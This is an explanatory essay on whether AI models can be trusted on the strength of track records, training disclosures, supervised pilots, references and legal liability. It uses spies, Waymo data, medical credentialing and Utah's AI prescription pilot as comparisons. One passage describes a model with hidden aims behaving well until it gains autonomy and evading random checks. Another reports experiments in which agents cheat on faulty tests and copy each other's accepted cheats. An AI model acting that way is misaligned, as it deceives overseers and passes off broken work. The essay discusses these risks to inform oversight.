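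John Walker's record was misleading for a different reason. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), which extended the list to 209 people, opens with his case. Walker, a radio operator with access to the US Navy's codes, betrayed the Navy for 20 years before anyone caught him, and each year he went undetected made his record look better.

Background checks still had some use. According to The Washington Times (2008), nine of the eleven most recent spies at that time had clearances, and three of those nine had hidden parts of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied. Closer checks might have stopped those three. Herbig also found that a growing share of offenders since 1990 had never held a clearance, so their cases can't show whether vetting works.

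These studies cover only spies who were caught and whose cases became public, and they don't compare those spies with people who stayed loyal. Millions of Americans have held clearances, so a list of 209 offenders over nearly seventy years is compatible with a very low rate of betrayal. The cases are more a reason to limit the damage any one trusted person can do than to distrust people with good records.

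Herbig and Wiskoff's finding is reassuring in one respect. If few applicants intend to spy from the start, people who behave well for years purely to win access must be rare. One likely reason is that such a plan takes years of a person's life and may still fail. A bookkeeper who planned to rob the owner in ten years would have to work honestly until then, and the owner might sell the shop first.

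Nobody has a comparable figure for models, and it is unclear whether waiting would have any downside for a model. Customers give more freedom to systems that have behaved well, and Anthropic has said that it plans to widen its models' autonomy as trust grows. A model with its own aims that understood this would have a reason to behave well until it had more freedom. Random checks can catch an agent that misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is looking, but they would not catch one that is waiting for larger responsibilities. The owner's best protection is to raise the model's payment limit slowly, and never above what she could afford to lose, so that the model would gain too little to make waiting worthwhile.

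### Counting miles

Driverless cars have the best-documented track record of any system that depends on machine learning. Before most of that record existed, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how long it would need to be. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as people, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing three by the 2013 death rate. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

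That calculation assumes that nobody dies. If the cars kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers do, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. A smaller improvement would take even longer to prove. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks. But with a fleet that large, the public would be relying on the cars before anyone had the evidence.

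That is roughly what has happened. At the time of the RAND report, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years with people ready to take over. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports that its cars were in about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Waymo counts all these crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

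This record meets the conditions for trust unusually well. Operators must report every crash that involves an injury or an airbag deployment, so serious failures are hard to miss. Nobody has suggested that the cars are driving carefully to win people's confidence. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports outside support from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles.

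The comparison group matters, as it did for former offenders. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars. It adjusts for which parts of each city its cars use most, but not for the time of day. Comparing with all drivers is right for a city council that wants to know whether Waymo makes its streets safer. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison, but Waymo says no public data exists for taxi drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so having newer cars explains little of the gap.

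The comparison also leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven too little, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

Waymo's figures combine every version of its software since the service began, because dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for each. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total to the end of September 2025 as 127 million, so more than half of the miles have been driven since then. But a passenger today rides with the current version, which may have been in use for only a few weeks.

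For serious injuries, that may be enough. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without one would show that a new version does better. Waymo (2026) put its total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so it drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, 14 million miles would take less than four weeks. For deaths, the 275 million miles would take well over a year, and the company would probably have changed the software again before then. Waymo relies on tests before each release to make up for the missing road data.

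### Which agent the record belongs to

The bookkeeper who arrives on Friday is the same person the shop owner employed on Monday. He may have changed his mind about something, but he has the same memories and habits, and the same reputation to protect. With an AI, "the model" could mean a particular set of weights, those weights with particular instructions, or a single conversation, and a track record may belong to one of these but not the others.

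An update changes a model's weights, so the old version's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that training left the relevant dispositions unchanged, and developers can't yet predict that reliably. Even a small chance of a new fault can matter more than a long record. Suppose the old version completed 3 million tasks without failing, but one update in 200 introduces a fault that makes a model fail once in every 100 tasks. Immediately after an update, the average risk per task from such faults is 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times the limit of 1 in a million that the old record supported.

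Common faults show up quickly. A model with this fault would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without failing, so after 300 clean tasks the chance that the update introduced it falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 4,000. But a fault that appeared only when a supplier offered a bribe could stay hidden for years. The owner should therefore check many more entries for a while after each update. For rare circumstances, she should treat the new version much as she would a new employee, unless the developer has tested those circumstances directly.

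Changing a model's instructions can affect its behavior as much as updating the model. For example, one of Nief and colleagues' models named wolves far less often without the background instructions used in its training. A track record under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another, even if the weights are the same.

If a thousand shops use AI bookkeepers with the same weights and similar instructions, each owner can count all of the shops' experience as evidence about her own copy. She can't do this with human bookkeepers, because another shop's honest bookkeeper is a different person. But the copies also share their flaws. If fraudsters discover a form of invoice that fools one copy, they can send it to all thousand shops on the same day, and nothing in the pooled record will have revealed the flaw beforehand.

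### Agents that copy each other's cheating

A model's track record can also fail to carry over when the agents around it change, even if its weights and rules stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer required to pass.

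Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's previous submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents may have copied the cheat because they took its acceptance as permission, or because it showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not. Vaid's results suggest that both reasons contributed. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Permission therefore mattered, but most agents still copied without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them went on to cheat.

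One sentence could undo an agent's good conduct, even without a bad example. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. The sentence was true and did not withdraw the rule against cheating. An owner who added a similarly harmless-looking note to her bookkeeping model's instructions, such as that balanced ledgers are accepted without further review, would have no reason to think she had changed anything important.

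The models differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its rate of cheating in this situation is below about 3.6%, though the true upper limit is higher because the 84 cases came from only 14 problems. Vaid also mentions another team's experiments in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so which model copies cheats least may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted.

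People are also influenced by those around them.

 

Vaid cites experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answers, and later studies in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had done so. Espionage also spreads through personal ties. Walker ran a ring of spies, and Herbig found that family or friends had brought in 40% of the Americans recruited to spy since 1990. A bookkeeper who was honest for twenty years in a strict firm might start padding expenses at a firm where everyone does it and the boss approves them.

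Bad habits may last longer in people than in AI agents. A bookkeeper who learns to pad expenses can take the habit to his next job. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time without showing them teammates' work. Of those shown an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the rest. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, though it might not if the copies shared a memory that contained the cheat, or if a developer later trained on the accepted work.

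Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Nobody labelled any of the work as accepted, yet 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings that the test was faulty. In smaller teams, after a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% did when the file showed it as accepted.

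The order of events therefore matters when several agents work together. If the shop owner's model starts exchanging invoices with her suppliers' models, the year it spent working alone on her ledgers is weak evidence of how it will behave after one of the models gets a false invoice accepted. She would do better to keep rejected and doubtful entries out of any file the models share, and to have someone check invoices before the system marks them as accepted.

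## Credentials, references and answerability

A newly qualified doctor has almost no track record, but patients let her treat them because she has a licence. To get it, she studied at a recognised school, passed an examination and worked under supervision. Senior doctors vouched for her, and their reputations would suffer if she turned out to be dangerous. If she harms a patient, the patient can sue her and the medical board can take the licence away. None of this requires anyone to know how she came by her character. If AI models had good counterparts to each of these safeguards, not knowing where their dispositions came from might matter as little as it does for her.

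The shop owner's bookkeeper may have no licence, since many places let anyone keep books. But the shop owner relied on some of the same things when she read his CV and phoned his former employer.

### Schooling

An employer who sees the name of a medical school knows roughly what its graduates studied and has probably worked with some of them. The closest equivalent for a model is what its developer publishes about the training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets. The summary covers where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

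These summaries are more useful to a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books than to the shop owner. The shop owner might learn from them that a model was trained on a lot of accounting textbooks. But neither law requires developers to publish how they scored the model's outputs in reinforcement learning, and scoring of that kind started OpenAI's trouble with goblins.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers on how much they disclose about their data and other matters, such as testing and use. A developer can score high by publishing a lot even if its training was poor, just as a college can publish a detailed syllabus for a bad course.

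Disclosure rules can also be withdrawn. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), from 28 December 2026 a federal rule will no longer require certified health-record systems in the United States to disclose the design and performance of their predictive tools.

Employers trust a medical school largely because its former students have gone on to treat patients competently. Without that record, even a complete syllabus would be weaker evidence of the school's quality. A developer's earlier models are the closest equivalent to former students, but the developer usually changes the training for each new model.

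### What Anthropic wants Claude to be

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a long description of the character it wants its Claude models to have. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith, who had argued that safe models need not have humanlike motives, wrote significant parts. Anthropic also uses the document in training, so it is meant to help produce the character it describes.

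Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, partly because of how they think training generalises. If Anthropic taught Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when that would not help, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. That could affect its behaviour in many other situations.

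In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) reads the document as an attempt at moral education and compares it to the "character bible" in which screenwriters describe who a character is. He finds in it Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for when no rule covers it. He counts only seven absolute prohibitions, but at least fourteen values that Claude has to weigh against one another. He admires the attempt, but says no one knows how to train practical wisdom.

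Askell and Carlsmith also compare Anthropic to a parent, but point out two differences. Anthropic has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and it has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it encourages.

Developers' intentions are poor evidence of how a model turned out, just as parents' intentions are poor evidence of how their children turned out. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training may accidentally leave Claude with "mistaken beliefs or flawed values", perhaps without Claude being aware of it. They therefore want Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other values, and to keep that priority even if the rest of its training goes wrong.

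They also write that how far we trust someone's judgement usually depends on our insight into their intentions and abilities, which we get from direct checks, a track record or both. The constitution is neither a check nor a track record, so by their own standard it can't establish that Claude is trustworthy. But it does give testers something to hold Anthropic to. For example, under the constitution Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so a tester who finds a difference has found a failure. A developer that hadn't published such a standard could more easily say that the model was working as intended.

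### Exam results and supervisors' opinions

In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) examined whether people who have watched a doctor work for years judge that doctor better than an examiner does. They followed 6,898 American doctors who finished their residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school, between 2016 and 2018, and looked at what happened to their patients over 455,120 hospital stays. The patients had a median age of 79 and were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

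Overall, 3.5% of the patients died within seven days. The death rate was 8.0% lower among patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the exam than among those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, or roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Patients of the top scorers were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within a week. Supervisors' ratings at the end of residency predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors had a 2.7% higher death rate than patients of poorly rated ones, but that difference could easily be chance.

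The ratings may still be useful. Given the margin of error, the death rate among highly rated doctors' patients could be about 5% lower. The study also covered only people who completed their training, so it could not test supervisors' most important judgment, that a trainee should not become a doctor at all.

The difference in patient outcomes between doctors with good and bad exam results is also fairly modest. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of the American licensing exam, attributes 5% of the variation in patients' chances of dying to the doctor and 12% to the hospital. Some of the hospital's share may reflect which patients it admits, but some may come from the doctor's colleagues and the hospital's procedures, which the doctor's licence doesn't cover.

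Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether such models help ordinary people decide what to do about their symptoms. Between August and October 2024, they gave scenarios such as a sudden, severe headache during a night out to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

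Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse at this than people without a model, and no better at choosing what to do.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

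Bean and colleagues also gave the models exam questions about the same conditions. A model sometimes scored above 80% while the people using it had success rates below 20%. The writer of an exam question has already picked out the facts that matter, whereas a patient may not know which ones to mention.

All three models are more than two years old and much weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date. Bean's team expects newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but does not know whether people using them will do better too. Nobody in the study talked to a doctor, so the study can't show how much more a doctor would have learned from the same people. But doctors have to practise on real patients before they can work alone, and an exam score is not evidence that a model has done anything equivalent.

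### Supervised practice in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began an experiment that resembles a residency for an AI system. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how patients can renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service. They choose from about 190 medicines, answer a few questions and pay $4. The system can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed, and it can't change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

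Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after the prescription has been sent. The system then works on its own and calls a clinician only when its rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the later stages differently, with doctors checking 10% of cases and then a random sample.

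During the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they wanted more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors. But the doctors worked for Doctronic, and the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had not agreed, so a second opinion could only raise the figure.

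The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. None of the disagreements between the system and its doctors had been rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

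These results are encouraging, but they come from a small trial. By the end of September patients had made 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. Even if doctors found nothing dangerous in 250 reviews of one group of medicines, they could only conclude, using the rule of three, that the rate of dangerous renewals was below about 1.2%. Reviews on this scale can catch frequent errors, but not a fatal mistake that happens once in 10,000 renewals.

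The kind of mistake matters too. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a renewal often requires a judgement about the patient, such as whether their condition has changed or a blood test is overdue. Utah's medical licensing board had similar worries and called for the programme to stop. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the head of the board learned about the programme from the news and that none of the five people overseeing it was a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

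In November 2026 Utah's AI office published a draft law that would set a stricter standard for supervision. A review would count as meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluated the particular output before it reached the patient and had the authority to reject it. Checking only a sample, as the shop owner does with one entry in fifty, would not count. Nor would checking afterwards or giving a clinician too many outputs to judge properly. By this definition, Doctronic's system stops getting meaningful review after the first stage. The draft would allow such systems only under temporary agreements with the state, like the one Doctronic already has.

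A resident also learns from supervision, because she can apply a senior doctor's correction to her next patient. Correcting one of Doctronic's renewals doesn't affect later ones until the company changes the system. The doctors thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them instead of renewing, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That might make it more useful, but the doctors' earlier reviews would then be evidence about a version no longer in use.

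### Referees for people and for models

The bookkeeper's former employer was an imperfect reference, because he chose her and she may have liked him or wanted to get rid of him. But she had seen him work on ordinary days when nobody was assessing him. If she had kept quiet about a theft, other business owners might have stopped believing her, and in some places the shop owner could have sued.

The referees for AI models differ in how independent they are and how much they can see. Doctronic's doctors could see every request, but the company employed them. People with an ordinary subscription can test a released model without asking its developer, but they see only its answers. Apollo Research saw much more when it worked with OpenAI on partly trained versions of o3. An outside group can do that sort of work only if the developer lets it, so a group that hopes to be invited back has some reason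 to be tactful.

Evaluators also tend to risk less than a good human referee. An accountant who approves false accounts can be sued and barred from practice, whereas a group that wrongly approves a model mostly risks its reputation, and only if someone discovers the mistake. It would help if someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluators, and if the evaluators could publish bad results without permission. Utah moved in this direction in October 2026, when it added outside evaluators along with new trials in areas such as acne care (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

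One advantage of models is that a second evaluator can run the first one's tests again on the same model, provided the developer still offers it. If the shop owner doubts what the bookkeeper's former employer told her, she can't send someone back to watch him at his old job. Evaluators who know that others may repeat their tests also have more to lose by being careless.

In Gray's study, supervisors had good access to residents and a professional duty to be honest, yet their ratings did not predict which doctors' patients would survive. This is a reason not to idealise human references. Reports of specific events may be more informative than overall ratings. For example, "He once told me about a mistake that I would never have found" is useful evidence about a bookkeeper, and an evaluator could report the same about a model.

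### Who stands behind an answer

Most of what the bookkeeper knows about tax he learned from other people. If he says that a threshold has changed, the owner can ask where he heard it. He might have read it in a tax office newsletter, whose author had the new regulation in front of them. At each step somebody said it was true, and had some reputation to lose if it wasn't.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) describes science as a network in which nobody can check everything, so each person checks some of what they receive and relies on others to catch the rest. People who pass on errors may lose some of their reputation.

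A model's answer breaks this chain. McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler (2025), in *Trust in foundation models and GenAI*, point out that generated text does not come directly from any primary source. A sentence about the tax threshold may draw on thousands of pages, some of them out of date, and perhaps none of them makes that exact claim. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish trust in the training data, in the model and in its developers. The owner could have good reason to trust the tax office's pages without knowing whether the model has combined them correctly with the rest of its training data.

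Models that search the web and cite their sources can repair part of the chain, but only if the owner opens the cited page and reads it. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model wrote without access to the literature, and 44.5% of the references in those proposals were invented.

Kubsch's remedy is for readers to be more vigilant, using what they already know to judge how unreliable a claim is likely to be and scrutinising it accordingly. This should work for the shop owner, who knows her own business, but it is less useful to someone with a frightening headache. In Bean's study, 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions people listed in their final answers, so people were only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad. Kubsch accepts that vigilance requires some prior knowledge, but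 credentials are most useful to people who don't have it, and telling them to be careful does not replace the missing witnesses.

### Who answers for the harm

The prospect of disgrace, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence gives a professional a reason to behave well. If that fails, a court can award the victim damages and a licensing board can stop the professional from practising. A model has no savings or social standing to lose, so the pressure has to fall on the people who build and deploy it.

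Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something non-human. Some proposals would license a company instead. A bill in the Iowa Legislature would license "a corporate or legal entity" to run clinical AI services, and Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) promotes a licence with the same name rather than a ban on these services. Taking away a company's licence could protect far more patients than striking off one doctor, because every copy of the system would have to stop. It would also leave all of the system's patients without the service on the same day, so regulators might be reluctant to do it.

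In its first agreement with Doctronic, Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as it keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026). The draft law would not let such agreements waive liability for malpractice. If a system acted before a clinician had reviewed its decision, patients could sue whoever controlled it as they would sue a doctor. That includes the developer and anyone else with the practical ability to configure the system or switch it off. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them without having to find out whether the fault came from the original training or from a later adjustment.

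Unknown origins may still make it harder for victims to win compensation in court. Malpractice and negligence cases usually depend on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. A developer might train a model carefully and still produce one with a harmful disposition that nobody could have predicted. Rozenshtein suggests that Anthropic could cite its constitution in its defence, arguing that teaching a model good judgement was the most reasonable way to prevent harm. If a court agreed, the victim might get nothing. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care, would avoid this. It would also give developers a reason to look for faults that nobody yet expects them to find.

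The pressure can also fall on the wrong person. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults considered a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. This rose to 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who expects to be blamed for ignoring the AI has a reason to go along with it even when she thinks it is wrong, and if she does, she is not much of a check on it. Utah's draft would give some protection to clinicians who followed an AI's mistake that they could not reasonably have detected.

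Even when the law holds the right company liable, the threat of being sued deters it only if people notice the harm. Suppose a fault in a bookkeeping model costs a thousand shops £500 each, or £500,000 in total, and would cost the developer £100,000 to fix. If every shop would claim its money back, fixing the fault is cheaper. If only one owner in ten would notice, the developer can expect claims of £50,000 and saves money by leaving the fault alone. The threat is also too weak when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. A company worth £10 million can't lose more than that, whether it causes £10 million of damage or £1 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer would want to know about the risk before agreeing to cover it.

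Answerability is therefore enough when the owner would notice the loss and could prove its cause, money would make up for it, and the company responsible could pay. These conditions may all hold if the model pays an invoice twice, and then she needs to know little about its dispositions. They do not all hold for a padded invoice that nobody queries, or for a patient who dies because of a renewal that should not have gone through. She should also read her contract, because software companies often limit what they will pay to the price of the subscription. If she downloaded the weights for free and runs the model on her own computer, she may have nobody to sue.
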